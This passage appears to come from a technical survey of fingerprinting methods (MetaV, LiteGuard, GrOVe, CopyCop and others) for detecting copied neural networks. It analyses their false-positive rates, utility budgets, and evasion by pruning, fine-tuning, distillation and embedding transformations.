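Counting matching answers works only for models that output classes. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *MetaV*, replace the count with a small neural network, so their detector can also handle models that predict a quantity or generate images. MetaV joins a suspect's outputs on 100 inputs into one long vector, and the network classifies the vector as coming from a copy or an independent model. The training adjusts the inputs and the network at the same time to maximize

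log p₊(V) + (1/|C|) · Σ log p₊(c) + (1/|I|) · Σ log p₋(i)

where c runs over a set C of modified copies and i over a set I of independent models. The network assigns a model the probability p₊ of being a copy and p₋ of being independent. Computing the whole sum at every step would be slow, so each step uses the victim, one random copy and one random independent model.

Pan and colleagues tested MetaV on a classifier of skin lesions, a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and a generator of clothing images. For each, they assembled 140 models. The skin-lesion set contained:

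| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Copies with some weights pruned | 18 |
| Copies with whole filters pruned | 30 |
| Fine-tuned or partly retrained copies | 8 |
| Distilled copies, in five architectures | 14 |
| Independent models for the same task, in five architectures | 60 |
| Models for unrelated tasks | 10 |

They split the 140 models at random into 70 for training and 70 for testing. MetaV identified every copy in the test set and flagged no independent models. None of the four earlier fingerprints they tried did both.

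The result is weak evidence of how well the detector handles unfamiliar modifications, because the random split put the same kinds of modification in the training and test sets. Each pruning setting appeared twice, so for each pruned copy in the test set, there was about an even chance that the other copy with the same setting was in the training set. Pan and colleagues also set the threshold using the test models, at a level that flagged none of the independent ones. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, zero false positives among about 35 independent models would give a 95% upper bound of 8.2% on the FPR.

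Their other measure partly addresses the concern about the threshold. For every threshold between 0 and 1, they take the smaller of the share of copies caught and the share of independent models cleared, then average the results. The average was 0.86 for skin lesions and above 0.98 for the other two tasks, so most thresholds would have worked well on these models. The average also rose steadily as the training collection grew. But they estimate that training 100 models on full ImageNet would take more than 50 days on mid-range hardware.

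### Perfect scores from smaller tests

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, trained their detector on only ten models, five copies of the victim and five independent models. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that makes a model misclassify almost any image. The owner computes one for the victim and records a suspect model's outputs on 100 images with and without it. A network called an encoder turns these outputs into a vector, and is trained to place copies near the victim and independent models far from it. The test images and the perturbation come from the victim alone, so only the encoder can overfit to the ten training models.

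The AUC was 1.0 on two image collections and 0.98 on a third. In a test on clothing images, modified copies kept a similarity above 0.88 after fine-tuning, pruning of up to 60% and rounding of the weights to 8 bits. Adversarial training hid the copies after 270 rounds but reduced their utility by 0.17. An encoder trained for one victim also worked fairly well for another, with an average similarity of 0.85 for copies and 0.33 for independent models. An owner of several models might therefore not need a new collection for each.

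However, none of the independent models had the victim's architecture, so the test left out what may be the hardest fair case. Peng and colleagues also report a confidence above 99.99%, which comes from a statistical test of whether a suspect is more similar to the victim than independent models are on average. An unusual independent model could pass that test too, so the figure does not mean that the FPR is below 0.01%.

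*GNNFingers* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a method for graph networks, combined specially constructed graphs with a verification module. The paper reported 100% of copies caught and 100% of independent models cleared in tests with 200 suspects, for both graph and node classification. In a 2026 comparison that allowed one trained copy and one trained independent model, GNNFingers had an AUC of 0.608 on a molecular task, with a standard deviation of 0.165 between runs. The task was different, so this does not refute the original result, but it suggests the method needs a large collection of models.

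### One small classifier for each input

That comparison appears in *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), by the four researchers who wrote the AnaFP paper. They argue that MetaV overfits because it trains too many parameters together. On CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, each of MetaV's 100 inputs has 3,072 numbers. Its original network, with three layers and 100 hidden units, would take in 10,000 outputs, 100 for each input. Together, the inputs and the network would have about 1.32 million parameters, trained to fit a few dozen models at most.

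LiteGuard trains each input x separately, with its own one-layer classifier. If a model answers y, the classifier computes

v(y) = σ( Σ wₖyₖ )

where σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Each pair of input and classifier has 3,172 parameters on CIFAR-100. With B(v, 1) = −log v and B(v, 0) = −log(1 − v), its loss is

0.5 · B(v(V(x)), 1) + 1.0 · B(v(c(x)), 1) + 1.5 · B(v(i(x)), 0)

for the victim V, a random model c from the set of copies and a random independent model i. The weights balance the two sides, so copies do not dominate. LiteGuard averages the scores of 100 such pairs and compares the result with a threshold.

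The other change is to use checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model that developers save during training. They add variety with almost no extra computation. Very early checkpoints answer nearly at random and very late ones resemble the finished model, so LiteGuard samples from the later part of training, such as every 20th epoch from 400 to 600.

Yang and colleagues tested both changes on CIFAR-100, separately and together. The AUCs were:

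| | Without checkpoints | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier for all inputs | 0.676 (MetaV) | 0.809 |
| One classifier per input | 0.793 | 0.936 (LiteGuard) |

The two changes help about equally, and their gains add up. The AUC fell as more inputs shared a classifier, to 0.906 with groups of ten and 0.853 with groups of 50. With so few training models, a more flexible detector performed worse. On the molecular task, giving each classifier four layers instead of one reduced the AUC from 0.803 to 0.725.

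### Detection without any modified copies in training

In these tests, LiteGuard trained on no modified copies at all. Its set of copies held only the victim and the victim's checkpoints, and its independent set held one model with its checkpoints. The test used 91 copies, made up of the victim and 15 versions for each of six modifications, and 100 independent models of various architectures. The AUCs by modification were:

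| Modification | Images | Protein regression | Tabular data | Molecules | Weather series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 0.955 | 0.981 | 0.927 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.834 | 0.964 |
| Noise, then fine-tuning | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.791 | 0.962 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.812 | 0.957 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 0.770 | 0.947 |
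| Distillation | 0.786 | 0.534 | 0.991 | 0.645 | 0.991 |
| All copies | 0.936 | 0.902 | 0.977 | 0.803 | 0.971 |
| All copies, MetaV | 0.676 | 0.824 | 0.783 | 0.598 | 0.854 |

A detector can evidently learn to recognize many modified copies without training on any. Checkpoints may help because they expose it to the changes that further training makes in a model, and fine-tuning is a form of further training. On images, LiteGuard also did well against adversarial fine-tuning, which starts from the victim's weights. Adversarial training defeated conferrable examples, but that earlier attack trained a new network from scratch.

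Distillation also trains a new network, but the results on distilled copies are much worse on three of the five tasks. On protein regression, LiteGuard's 0.534 is barely better than chance. Even on images, ADV-TRA, a fingerprint designed for classifiers, did better than LiteGuard on distilled copies, with 0.816. This is a serious gap because a copier who can only query the victim has to use something like distillation.

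Training on more models improved the results considerably. On molecules, LiteGuard's AUC rose from 0.803 with one trained model per set to 0.858 with two and 0.944 with five. MetaV needed ten per set to reach 0.849, and with 30 it slightly exceeded LiteGuard's 0.944. MetaV's poor scores in the table are therefore due as much to a shortage of training models as to bad design.

There is only one victim model, so every other model in the set of copies must be a modified version of it. The improvement could come from these modified copies, from the additional independent models, or from both. LiteGuard's experiments do not separate the two effects, and GrOVe's repair left the same question open.

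Another weakness of the one-model setting is that, on four of the five tasks, the single independent model had a different architecture from the victim. On images, for instance, the victim was a ResNet-18 and the independent model was a DenseNet-169. A detector trained on these two could partly learn to tell ResNets from DenseNets. It would then tend to flag an independent ResNet-18, and an AUC over 100 mixed models would not show how often this happened.

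### What the AUC leaves out

LiteGuard's main results are all AUCs, and an AUC over several kinds of copy is the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by the number of copies of that kind. The fairly good AUC of 0.902 on protein regression combines about 0.99 on five modifications with near-chance performance on the sixth.

An AUC also does not determine how many copies a detector misses at an acceptable FPR. If the scores of copies and independent models follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.936 implies that the detector misses 57% of copies at an FPR of 1%, and 31% at an FPR of 5%. But a detector that ranks five-sixths of the copies above every independent model, and does only slightly better than chance on the rest, can have the same AUC. It would miss at most 17% of copies at an FPR of 0%.

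Yang and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold to limit false accusations, and treat a positive result as a reason for further investigation. They do not report false positive and false negative rates for such a threshold, so a verifier cannot tell from their results how many copies the threshold would miss.

### When the outputs no longer match

A larger collection does not help if the detector cannot process the suspect model's outputs. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a copier who keeps most of a stolen image model, replaces its final layers and fine-tunes it for a different task. For example, a model that named the main object in a picture might now outline every object. MetaV and LiteGuard train their classifiers on outputs in the victim model's format, so they cannot process outputs in the new format.

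UniReFP converts each answer, whatever its format, into a list of the object classes present in the picture. It optimizes groups of images so that a classifier built on the victim's main layers gives the same list for every image in a group, while independent models give lists that vary. Each training step uses a random subset of the independent models to keep the images from overfitting to a fixed collection. A suspect counts as a copy if its lists are consistent enough within the groups. The comparison still depends on the old and new tasks sharing object classes.

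## How much accuracy a copier will give up

No detector can catch every modified copy. If a copier sets all the weights to zero, for example, the copy gives the same answer to every input and retains nothing of the victim model. Researchers therefore require detectors to catch only copies that are still worth using, usually judged by their accuracy. The utility budget, written δ, is the largest loss of accuracy that researchers assume a copier will accept to avoid detection.

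To state the assumption exactly, let B be a baseline accuracy and let A(δ) be the set of modifications that leave a copy with an accuracy of at least B − δ. For a modification a, FNR(a) is the share of copies altered in that way that the detector misses. The detector's robustness is then

max over a in A(δ) of FNR(a), with the threshold set so that FPR ≤ α

and a lower value is better. The formula takes the maximum because the copier picks the modification. It limits the FPR because a detector that flags every model would otherwise count as perfectly robust. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, come close to this when they measure robustness as the share of copies caught at fixed FPRs. But a share of a mixed set of copies is an average, and it can hide one modification that nearly always escapes.

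*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how well watermarks resist removal, defines robustness through a game. A coin toss decides whether the owner receives an altered copy or a model trained without the victim. The copier wins if the owner can tell which it is with probability at most 0.5 + ε. That probability equals 1 − (FPR + FNR)/2, where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, so the copier wins when the two rates add up to at least 1 − 2ε. The altered copy must also be "well-trained", which in the survey's experiments means it loses no more than five percentage points of accuracy.

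Raising δ adds modifications to A(δ) and removes none, so a given detector's worst FNR cannot fall. A detector that is robust at a δ of ten points is therefore also robust at two.

### Measured from the victim or from the copy

The baseline B can be the accuracy of the victim or that of the copy before anyone modifies it. Copying itself costs accuracy, so the two baselines put different copies inside the same budget. The table applies both to GrOVe's Type 1 copies, with all figures in percentage points:

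| Graph | Lost by copying once | Left of a five-point budget measured from the victim | Lost by copying twice, measured from the victim | Lost by copying twice, measured from the first copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Amazon | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| CiteSeer | 4.7 | 0.3 | 12.3 | 7.6 |
| CoAuthor | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| DBLP | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| PubMed | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

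On CiteSeer, making the copy already loses almost five points of accuracy relative to the victim. If the copier will accept at most five points less than the victim, almost any pruning would exceed that limit, and the verifier would hardly need pruned copies in the training set. If the limit is instead measured from the copy's accuracy, the copier can lose five more points through pruning, and including pruned copies matters a great deal.

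Waheed and colleagues do not say which baseline they mean, and their summary of the accuracy lost by copying twice is inconsistent. They report a loss of at least three points on ACM, which is correct only if measured from the victim. They report about eight points on Amazon, which is correct for Type 1 copies only if measured from the first copy. Their figure of about 12 points on CiteSeer fits either Type 1 copies measured from the victim or Type 2 copies measured from the first copy. With either baseline, Type 1 copies of copies on Amazon and CiteSeer lost more than five points. GrOVe still caught them, so it did more than its criterion required on those two graphs.

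The unmodified copy is a better baseline than the victim for predicting how much accuracy a copier will give up. A copier deciding whether to alter a working copy will compare the altered version with the copy as it stands, because the accuracy lost in copying is gone either way. A customer choosing between the two services would instead compare the copy with the victim.

### Where the five points come from

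GrOVe's training stops at a pruning ratio of 0.4 because copies pruned further lost more than five points of accuracy on every graph. Waheed and colleagues write that a larger loss "greatly reduces model utility" and is enough to deter a copier. They cite no source and give no figures for what copies cost to make or sell for. Lukas and colleagues use the same five-point threshold in *SoK*, measured from the watermarked victim, and give no reason either, so it looks like a convention.

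Other papers set different limits. The 85.55% floor for conferrable examples was 3.75 points below the victim's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues pruned copies until accuracy had dropped by 10%. *ChainMarks* (2025), a watermarking paper, requires an altered copy to keep at least 90% of the watermarked model's accuracy. This relative limit allows a loss of 9.3 points from an accuracy of 92.6% but only 7.0 points from 69.6%. *DeepTracer* (2025) claims robustness as long as the loss stays within "an acceptable range", but gives no number. For language models, *EverTracer* (2025) uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. It tests pruning 5% of the model with two methods and 20% with two others, because heavier pruning raised perplexity.

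To strengthen their fingerprint, Zhou and colleagues alter features in the victim's training data, which lowers the victim's own accuracy by up to 5%. They call this a "marginal impact". If an owner can give up that much accuracy for better evidence, a copier might give up as much to avoid being caught, which makes the five points look more doubtful.

Even if a copier would give up five points of accuracy, a pruning ratio of 0.4 would be a poor proxy for that limit. On Zhou and colleagues' version of the Amazon graph, removing 20% of the weights lowered accuracy by about 10% in one setting. They tested ratios from 0.1 to 0.5, stopping once accuracy had dropped by 10%, and some of their plots end at 0.1 and others at 0.5. By contrast, the image classifier that Lukas and colleagues used to test conferrable examples lost only 1.3 points with 70% of its weights removed. A verifier who assumes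 a five-point budget should choose the pruning ratios for each victim by measuring the accuracy of its pruned copies.

Measuring a copy's accuracy loss precisely takes a large test set. On ACM's 303 test nodes, one copy's accuracy of 88.8% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points in either direction. Comparing the copy with its baseline on the same nodes or averaging over several copies reduces the error. But Type 2 copies of copies on Amazon averaged 69.8% accuracy with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 21.6 points, which is too wide to tell whether a typical copy of that kind loses five points or less.

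### From two points to ten

The tests of conferrable examples show what a change in δ does to the list of copies a detector must catch. The victim there was 89.30% accurate:

| Budget δ | Lowest accuracy allowed | Pruned copies within the budget | Other copies that a smaller budget excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 87.30% | 70% of weights removed | |
| 5 points | 84.30% | 70% and 80% removed | Copies with a reset last layer and all layers retrained; copies made with CINIC images; Knockoff copies |
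| 10 points | 79.30% | 70%, 80% and 90% removed | |

A verifier who assumes a copier will give up as many as ten points of accuracy, rather than two, would have to add to the training set copies with 80% and 90% of their weights removed. Whether this leads to more false accusations depends on how similar those copies are to independent models.

Suppose that a detector gives each model one similarity score, with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Independent models average 0, unmodified copies average 4, and each point of lost accuracy lowers a copy's average by 0.3. These numbers are invented. If the verifier keeps the FPR at 5%, the threshold is 1.64, and the results for the most heavily altered copies within the budget are:

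| Budget δ | Average score at the edge of the budget | Copies missed at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.4 | 4.0% |
| 5 points | 2.5 | 19.6% |
| 10 points | 1.0 | 74.0% |

Because the curves are symmetrical, the last column also gives the FPR the verifier would have to accept to miss only 5% of those copies. At ten points, the verifier would accuse about three in four independent developers. A detector with a second useful measurement could do better, but by the total-variation bound, enlarging the set of copies can still never lower the smallest achievable sum of errors.

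The inequality behind AnaFP leads to the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues require its fingerprints to survive every modification that preserves performance, so allowing for a larger loss of accuracy leaves fewer usable fingerprints.

A large budget may also cause a different kind of false accusation. The independent models in a training set are usually well trained, so if many of the example copies are heavily damaged, the detector can lower its training error by learning that inaccurate models are copies. An honest developer whose model is poor could then be accused. GrOVe's tests don't cover this case, because the independent models in them were about as accurate as the victim.

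In the invented example, a copy becomes less similar to the victim as it loses accuracy, but real modifications need not work that way. In the conferrable-examples tests, none of the changes that escaped detection lowered accuracy by more than 1.15 points, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 even produced a copy 0.45 points more accurate than the victim. A copier willing to lose two points could have used any of these changes. Copies with 80% of their weights removed lost twice as much accuracy and were still detected.

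### The case for a cut-off, and its weaknesses

There is a good argument for leaving copies out of the detector's training set once they are too inaccurate to compete with the original. An owner loses money to a copy mainly when customers use it instead of the original, and they have less reason to do so if it makes noticeably more mistakes. Catching a nearly worthless copy therefore brings the owner little, while training on such copies can lead the detector to flag independently developed models as stolen.

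Zhou and colleagues add that a copy must keep approximating the victim to stay accurate, so a copier cannot remove the evidence of theft without making the copy less accurate. Their pruning results mostly support this. On four of five graphs, pruning lowered the copies' accuracy with hardly any effect on the detector. On the fifth, Amazon, the detector's accuracy dropped by about 5%, but by then the copies had lost about 10% of theirs.

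The weak point in this argument is that a model can be accurate without imitating the victim, by learning the task from true labels. A copier can replace imitation with this kind of learning, and fine-tuning does so in part. When Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned Type 1 copies end to end, accuracy rose on all six graphs, by between 0.3 and 3.2 points. On CoAuthor and DBLP, the fine-tuned copies were more accurate than the victim. On DBLP, their fidelity to the victim also fell, from 83.3% to 70.6%.

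GrOVe still caught these copies, but the result undermines the pruning cut-off, because fine-tuning could bring a copy pruned beyond 0.4 back within the budget. The conferrable-examples tests suggest how large this effect can be, since a copy with 80% of its weights removed lost only 2.33 points of accuracy. Those tests used an iterative method that normally alternates pruning with further training. The method also tends to remove the smallest weights, which does less damage than random pruning, so training is only part of the reason the loss was so small.

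Published removal research also reports small losses in model quality. In *SoK*, Lukas and colleagues found that removing watermarks lowered accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and at most three on ImageNet. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) bypassed ten language-model fingerprints while keeping the models highly useful.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure of what a copier values. Amazon's products fall into eight categories. If the categories were equally large, a modification that lowered accuracy by ten points in seven of them and left the eighth unchanged would lower the average by 8.75 points. A five-point limit excludes that copy, but a copier who sells only products in the eighth category would lose nothing by using it. Conversely, a loss of 40 points in one category lowers the average by only five. Some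 copiers may care more about fidelity, for example because they want to use the copy to prepare attacks on the victim. For them, the fine-tuned DBLP copies would be a poor choice despite their higher accuracy.

A five-point loss in accuracy also matters more on some tasks than on others. CoAuthor's victim model is wrong on 7.4% of nodes, so losing five points means about 68% more mistakes. DBLP's victim model is wrong on 30.4%, so the same loss means only about 16% more. A copier who paid little for the model can also charge less for it. None of the detector papers tries to measure how much accuracy customers would give up for a lower price, which varies by market.

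### When a copier could train a new model instead

A copier's willingness to lose accuracy depends on the alternative. Suppose that the copy is 90% accurate and that the copier's own data would support a model with an accuracy of 70%. Leaving aside costs and legal risk, the copier does better with an altered copy as long as it stays above 70%, so the budget is 20 points. If the copier could train a model with an accuracy of 89%, the budget would be one point. In general,

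δ = accuracy of the unmodified copy − accuracy of the best model the copier could train without the victim

Copiers with the least data have the most to gain from theft, so they will probably accept the largest loss of accuracy. A single limit is therefore unlikely to fit all copiers. A five-point cut-off may be too low for those with little data and too high for a well-resourced company.

By this measure, GrOVe's Type 1 copier had no reason to steal a model. It had as many training nodes as the victim model's owner, with their edges and true labels. Independent models trained on the owner's equally large share of the data were 0.9 to 5.2 points more accurate than the Type 1 copies on all six graphs, and the copier could presumably have done about as well with its own share. Training one model took six to 20 minutes. The experiment still fairly tests whether GrOVe recognizes copies, but it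 is a poor guide to how much accuracy a copier who needs a stolen model would give up.

Both papers by Lukas and colleagues deal with this by assuming the copier is short of labels, since otherwise there would be no need to steal. They note that reliable labels may be unavailable for medical data and that paying people to label examples is expensive. In *SoK*, at most a third of the copier's data has true labels. The survey sets no limit on the copier's computing power, but it records how long each attack takes. It calls an attack fast if it takes less than 25% of the time needed to train a model from scratch, and slow if it takes more than 75%.

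In those measurements, training a model on a single Tesla P100 GPU took about one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. Copying it by training a model already pretrained on other images on the victim's answers took about 40% of that time for CIFAR-10 and 25% for ImageNet. To get within five points of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10, this method needed about 5,000 images, while copying from scratch needed about 20,000. On ImageNet, both needed at least 500,000. The victim's answers took the place of true labels, so a copier with plenty of images but no labels probably saves more on labeling than on computing time.

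With enough labels and computing power, a copier can discard the copy and train an independent model, which no detector should flag. If a detector's FPR on such models is at most α, counting this replacement as a modification would put its worst FNR at 1 − α or higher, or at least 95% for an FPR of 5%. A claim that a detector withstands every modification that preserves accuracy is therefore false unless it is restricted to copiers with limited resources.

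A model trained only on true labels would be independent, but there is no sharp boundary before that point. The fingerprint of conferrable examples became unreliable once at least 60% of a copy's training labels were true ones instead of the victim's answers, and this change could not be seen in the copies' accuracy. A robustness claim can account for this by adding limits on labelled data and computing time to the definition of A(δ). For example, the claim might cover copies within five points of the victim's accuracy, provided the copier has true labels for at most a third of the data and uses less than a quarter of the original training time. An owner can compare those limits with the data and computing time a likely copier has.

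## Changes to the outputs that cost no accuracy

A copier can also try to escape detection without losing accuracy. For example, multiplying every embedding by five takes one line of code and leaves the embeddings just as useful, but moves them far from the victim's. The utility budget excludes only changes that make a copy less accurate, so even a budget of zero allows this one.

### Why the accuracy survives

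Customers usually feed embeddings into a model of their own, such as a classifier that computes its class scores as Wh + b from an embedding h. Suppose the copier replaces every h with h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed vector. A classifier trained on the new embeddings can reach exactly the same scores with

W′ = WA⁻¹ and b′ = b − WA⁻¹t

because W′h′ + b′ = Wh + b. Rotating, rescaling and shifting the embeddings all have this form. A copier can also lengthen the embeddings by appending zeros, and then rotate the result to hide them. None of these changes affects which nodes are closest to one another, so a customer who searches for similar nodes gets the same results too.

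GrOVe's perceptron, however, takes as input the squared differences between the suspect's embeddings and the victim's. If the victim embeds a node as (3, 4), a perfect copy has squared differences of (0, 0). If the copier then rotates the copy's embeddings by 90 degrees and doubles them, the node's embedding becomes (−8, 6) and the squared differences become (121, 4).

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, measured both effects on two face-recognition models and an OpenAI text-embedding model, using combined rotation, rescaling and shifting. The accuracies below are for the original models' embeddings, and the distances are mean squared distances between a copy and its victim:

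| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, MobileNet | 98.23% | 98.12% | 0.29 | 329.24 |
| Faces, Inception-ResNet | 98.78% | 98.70% | 0.26 | 25.65 |
| Spam detection | 96.32% | 94.80% | 0.04 | 25.36 |
| Film-review sentiment | 95.78% | 94.86% | 0.03 | 25.38 |
| News recommendation | 79.16% | 76.32% | 0.02 | 25.26 |
| News topics | 95.20% | 94.26% | 0.03 | 25.18 |

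The algebra predicts no loss, so the small losses probably arose because the prediction networks trained less well on rescaled inputs. The largest loss was 2.8 points, which is within a five-point limit.

Waheed and colleagues conjectured that a high-fidelity copy must have embeddings distributed like the victim's. The algebra also contradicts this, because rotating a copy's embeddings and adjusting its classifier to match leaves its answers unchanged. They tried to shift the distribution and failed, but a copier could have done it with a single matrix multiplication.

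### Inspecting the suspect model

Waheed and colleagues knew that a copier could transform the embeddings. To prevent this, they rely on their dispute procedure, in which the verifier runs the registered model itself and checks it for non-standard layers.

This inspection requires access to the suspect model's layers, so an owner who can only send queries to a suspect service cannot carry it out. If the accused developer won't hand the model over, the verifier would need trusted hardware or cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact about a model without revealing the model.

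Even full access may not be enough, because the copier can build a transformation into an existing layer. If a model's last layer computes Wm + b from its input m, the copier can store AW and Ab + t in place of W and b. The layer keeps its type and size but outputs the transformed embedding A(Wm + b) + t. If the layer also replaces negative numbers with zero, this no longer works for every rotation, but the copier can still reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number.

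Nandakumar and Chakrabarti point out an even simpler method, in which the copier transforms the victim's recorded embeddings and then trains the copy to reproduce the transformed ones. The resulting copy is an ordinary network, with no separate transformation step for an inspector to find.

### Training on rotated copies would not help

Adding rotated copies to the perceptron's training data, the remedy that worked for pruning, could cause false positives. The perceptron classifies one node at a time, and a rotation can move a single embedding to any point at the same distance from the origin. If the victim embeds a node as (3, 4), a rotated copy could embed it as (4, 3), and so could an independent model. Both would have squared differences of (1, 1) from the victim, so labelling the copy "similar" would train the perceptron to label the independent model "similar" too.

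More examples would not solve this, because one node's squared differences do not contain the necessary information. The same rotation moves all the embeddings, so the evidence of copying is in how they relate to one another. Rotations would also be hard to sample, because a rotation of GrOVe's 256-number embeddings has 32,640 adjustable angles, whereas four pruning ratios covered the relevant range of random pruning.

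### How CopyCop avoids comparing embeddings

CopyCop measures how the suspect's embeddings respond to small changes in the input, not how far they are from the victim's embeddings. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti base the method on the victim's stationary points.

A stationary point consists of a graph with its node features, one node, and a direction in which to change that node's features. Let h(x) be the node's embedding and w the direction, with length 1. The derivative in that direction is

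∇h = limit of ( h(x + ηw) − h(x) ) / η as the step η shrinks to zero

The point is stationary if ∇h is zero in every coordinate. A sufficiently small step in any direction then leaves the embedding almost unchanged, just as a small step from the bottom of a valley hardly changes the altitude.

Now suppose that a perfect copy outputs φ(h) instead of h, where φ is the copier's transformation. By the chain rule,

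∇φ(h) = J · ∇h

where J is the matrix of φ's partial derivatives at h. If ∇h is zero, the product is zero too, so every stationary point of the victim is also stationary for the copy. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti also assume that φ is locally invertible, which means that J never turns a nonzero vector into zero. The copy then has no additional stationary points, and its set is identical to the victim's.

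CopyCop assumes that copiers will not shorten the embeddings, because shortening loses information and is not locally invertible. However, *From Essence to Defense* (2025) tests watermarks against a copier who shortens OpenAI embeddings from 1,536 numbers to 1,024. By the chain rule, the victim's stationary points should remain stationary after any smooth transformation, including this one, but CopyCop's published tests do not include shortened embeddings.

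If copies were perfect, the detector could draw k of the victim's stationary points and label the suspect a copy if all of them are stationary for the suspect too. It would always detect a copy, so the only possible error would be a false positive. If at least a share γ of the victim's stationary points are not stationary for a given independent model, the chance of labeling that model a copy is at most (1 − γ)ᵏ. For γ = 0.1 and k = 40, that is 1.5%. But an independent model that shared all of the victim's stationary points would be labeled a copy no matter how many points the detector drew, so the test relies on the assumption that no such model exists.

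### The ratio β and a worked example

Real copies reproduce the victim's embeddings only approximately, so CopyCop relies on q, the relative change in an embedding after a small step, and compares two averages:

β = (average q at the victim's stationary points) / (average q at random points and directions)

The suspect counts as a copy if β ≤ θ, where θ is the threshold.

Take an invented victim that embeds a node with features a and b as (3 + (a − 1)², 4b). At a = b = 1, the first coordinate is at its minimum, so changing a hardly moves the embedding. The copy rotates the victim's embeddings by 90 degrees and doubles them, while the independent model embeds the node as (4a, 3b). With a step of 0.1, and the change in b standing in for the random steps, the results are:

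| Model | Embedding | After raising a | q for a | After raising b | q for b | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | (3, 4) | (3.01, 4) | 0.002 | (3, 4.4) | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| Copy | (−8, 6) | (−8, 6.02) | 0.002 | (−8.8, 6) | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| Independent model | (4, 3) | (4.4, 3) | 0.08 | (4, 3.3) | 0.06 | 1.33 |

The copy has exactly the victim's β, and any threshold between 0.025 and 1.33 separates it from the independent model. But the copy's squared differences from the victim are (121, 4), much larger than the independent model's (1, 1).

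To find stationary points, CopyCop starts from a realistic graph and adjusts the node features to make the victim's derivative as small as possible. A penalty for moving far from the original features keeps the test graphs realistic, so a copier cannot easily recognize and block them. The verifier needs only query access to the suspect. With 20 to 40 stationary points, the AUC is close to its maximum.

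The theory also shows how accurate a copy has to be for CopyCop to catch it. Let ε be the largest error in the copy's reproduction of the victim's embeddings, before any transformation. Let C and c be the most and the least that φ stretches the distance between two embeddings. For a small step η, and ε much smaller than η, the copy's β is at most a constant multiple of

(C/c)² · max(ε/η, η)

The step must therefore be small, but not so small that the copy's errors hide its effect. Rotation and rescaling stretch all distances equally, so C/c is 1. If a transformation stretches some distances ten times as much as others, the bound becomes 100 times weaker.

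### How independent models set the threshold

In theory, the threshold θ should be γ/2. Nobody knows γ, but an independent model's β should be at least about γ. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti therefore propose training several independent models on the victim's data and using their values of β as upper limits on γ. For example, if three such models had β values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, γ could be at most about 0.8, so θ should be at most about 0.4.

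An upper limit from three models is not a guarantee, since a fourth could have a much lower β. To keep the FPR below 5% with 95% confidence, the verifier would need the 59 held-back independent models that the Neyman–Pearson procedure requires. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti do not report the FPR at any threshold.

In their experiments, they replaced the ratio with a more stable score. They computed the percentile of each stationary point's q among the values from random points, then averaged these percentiles. A copy should score near 0, while an independent model should score about 50 if the victim's stationary points are no different from random points for that model. Most independent models did score about 50.

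### Tests on 14 datasets

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested CopyCop on 14 datasets, which included molecules, citations, products and financial networks. They trained models with five architectures and used each model in turn as the victim, with the others as independent models. For comparison, they also tested PreGIP, a watermark for graph networks:

| Victim's architecture | CopyCop's average AUC | CopyCop's lowest AUC on any dataset | PreGIP's average AUC |
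|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| GIN | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| ARMA | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| MixHop | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

CopyCop had a perfect AUC in 73% of the 70 combinations of dataset and architecture. However, the AUCs for ARMA are all multiples of 1/18 and the rest are multiples of 1/14, which suggests that each was calculated from as few as 18 or 14 comparisons between a copy and an independent model. Most of the independent models also had a different architecture from the victim, which may have made them easier to distinguish from copies.

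CopyCop's stable AUC at pruning ratios up to 0.4 is a trimmed mean over five datasets, so it leaves out the most extreme ones.

### The comparison with GrOVe

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti then applied 20 transformations to the copies' embeddings. For each independent model, they checked whether the detector ranked it above or below the copy, and whether the transformation changed that order. GrOVe cannot process three of the transformations, because they lengthen the embeddings, and the published averages count these as 100% failure. The last two columns give the averages without them:

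| Victim's architecture | GrOVe, all 20 | CopyCop, all 20 | GrOVe, other 17 | CopyCop, other 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 15% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| GIN | 22% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| GraphSAGE | 25% | 7% | 12% | 9% |
| ARMA | 26% | 10% | 13% | 12% |
| MixHop | 16% | 6% | 2% | 8% |

GrOVe cannot judge a copy with longer embeddings, so it is fair to count these cases as failures. But these three transformations account for 15 percentage points of every GrOVe average. On the other 17 transformations, GrOVe's ranking was more stable than CopyCop's for two architectures and less stable for three.

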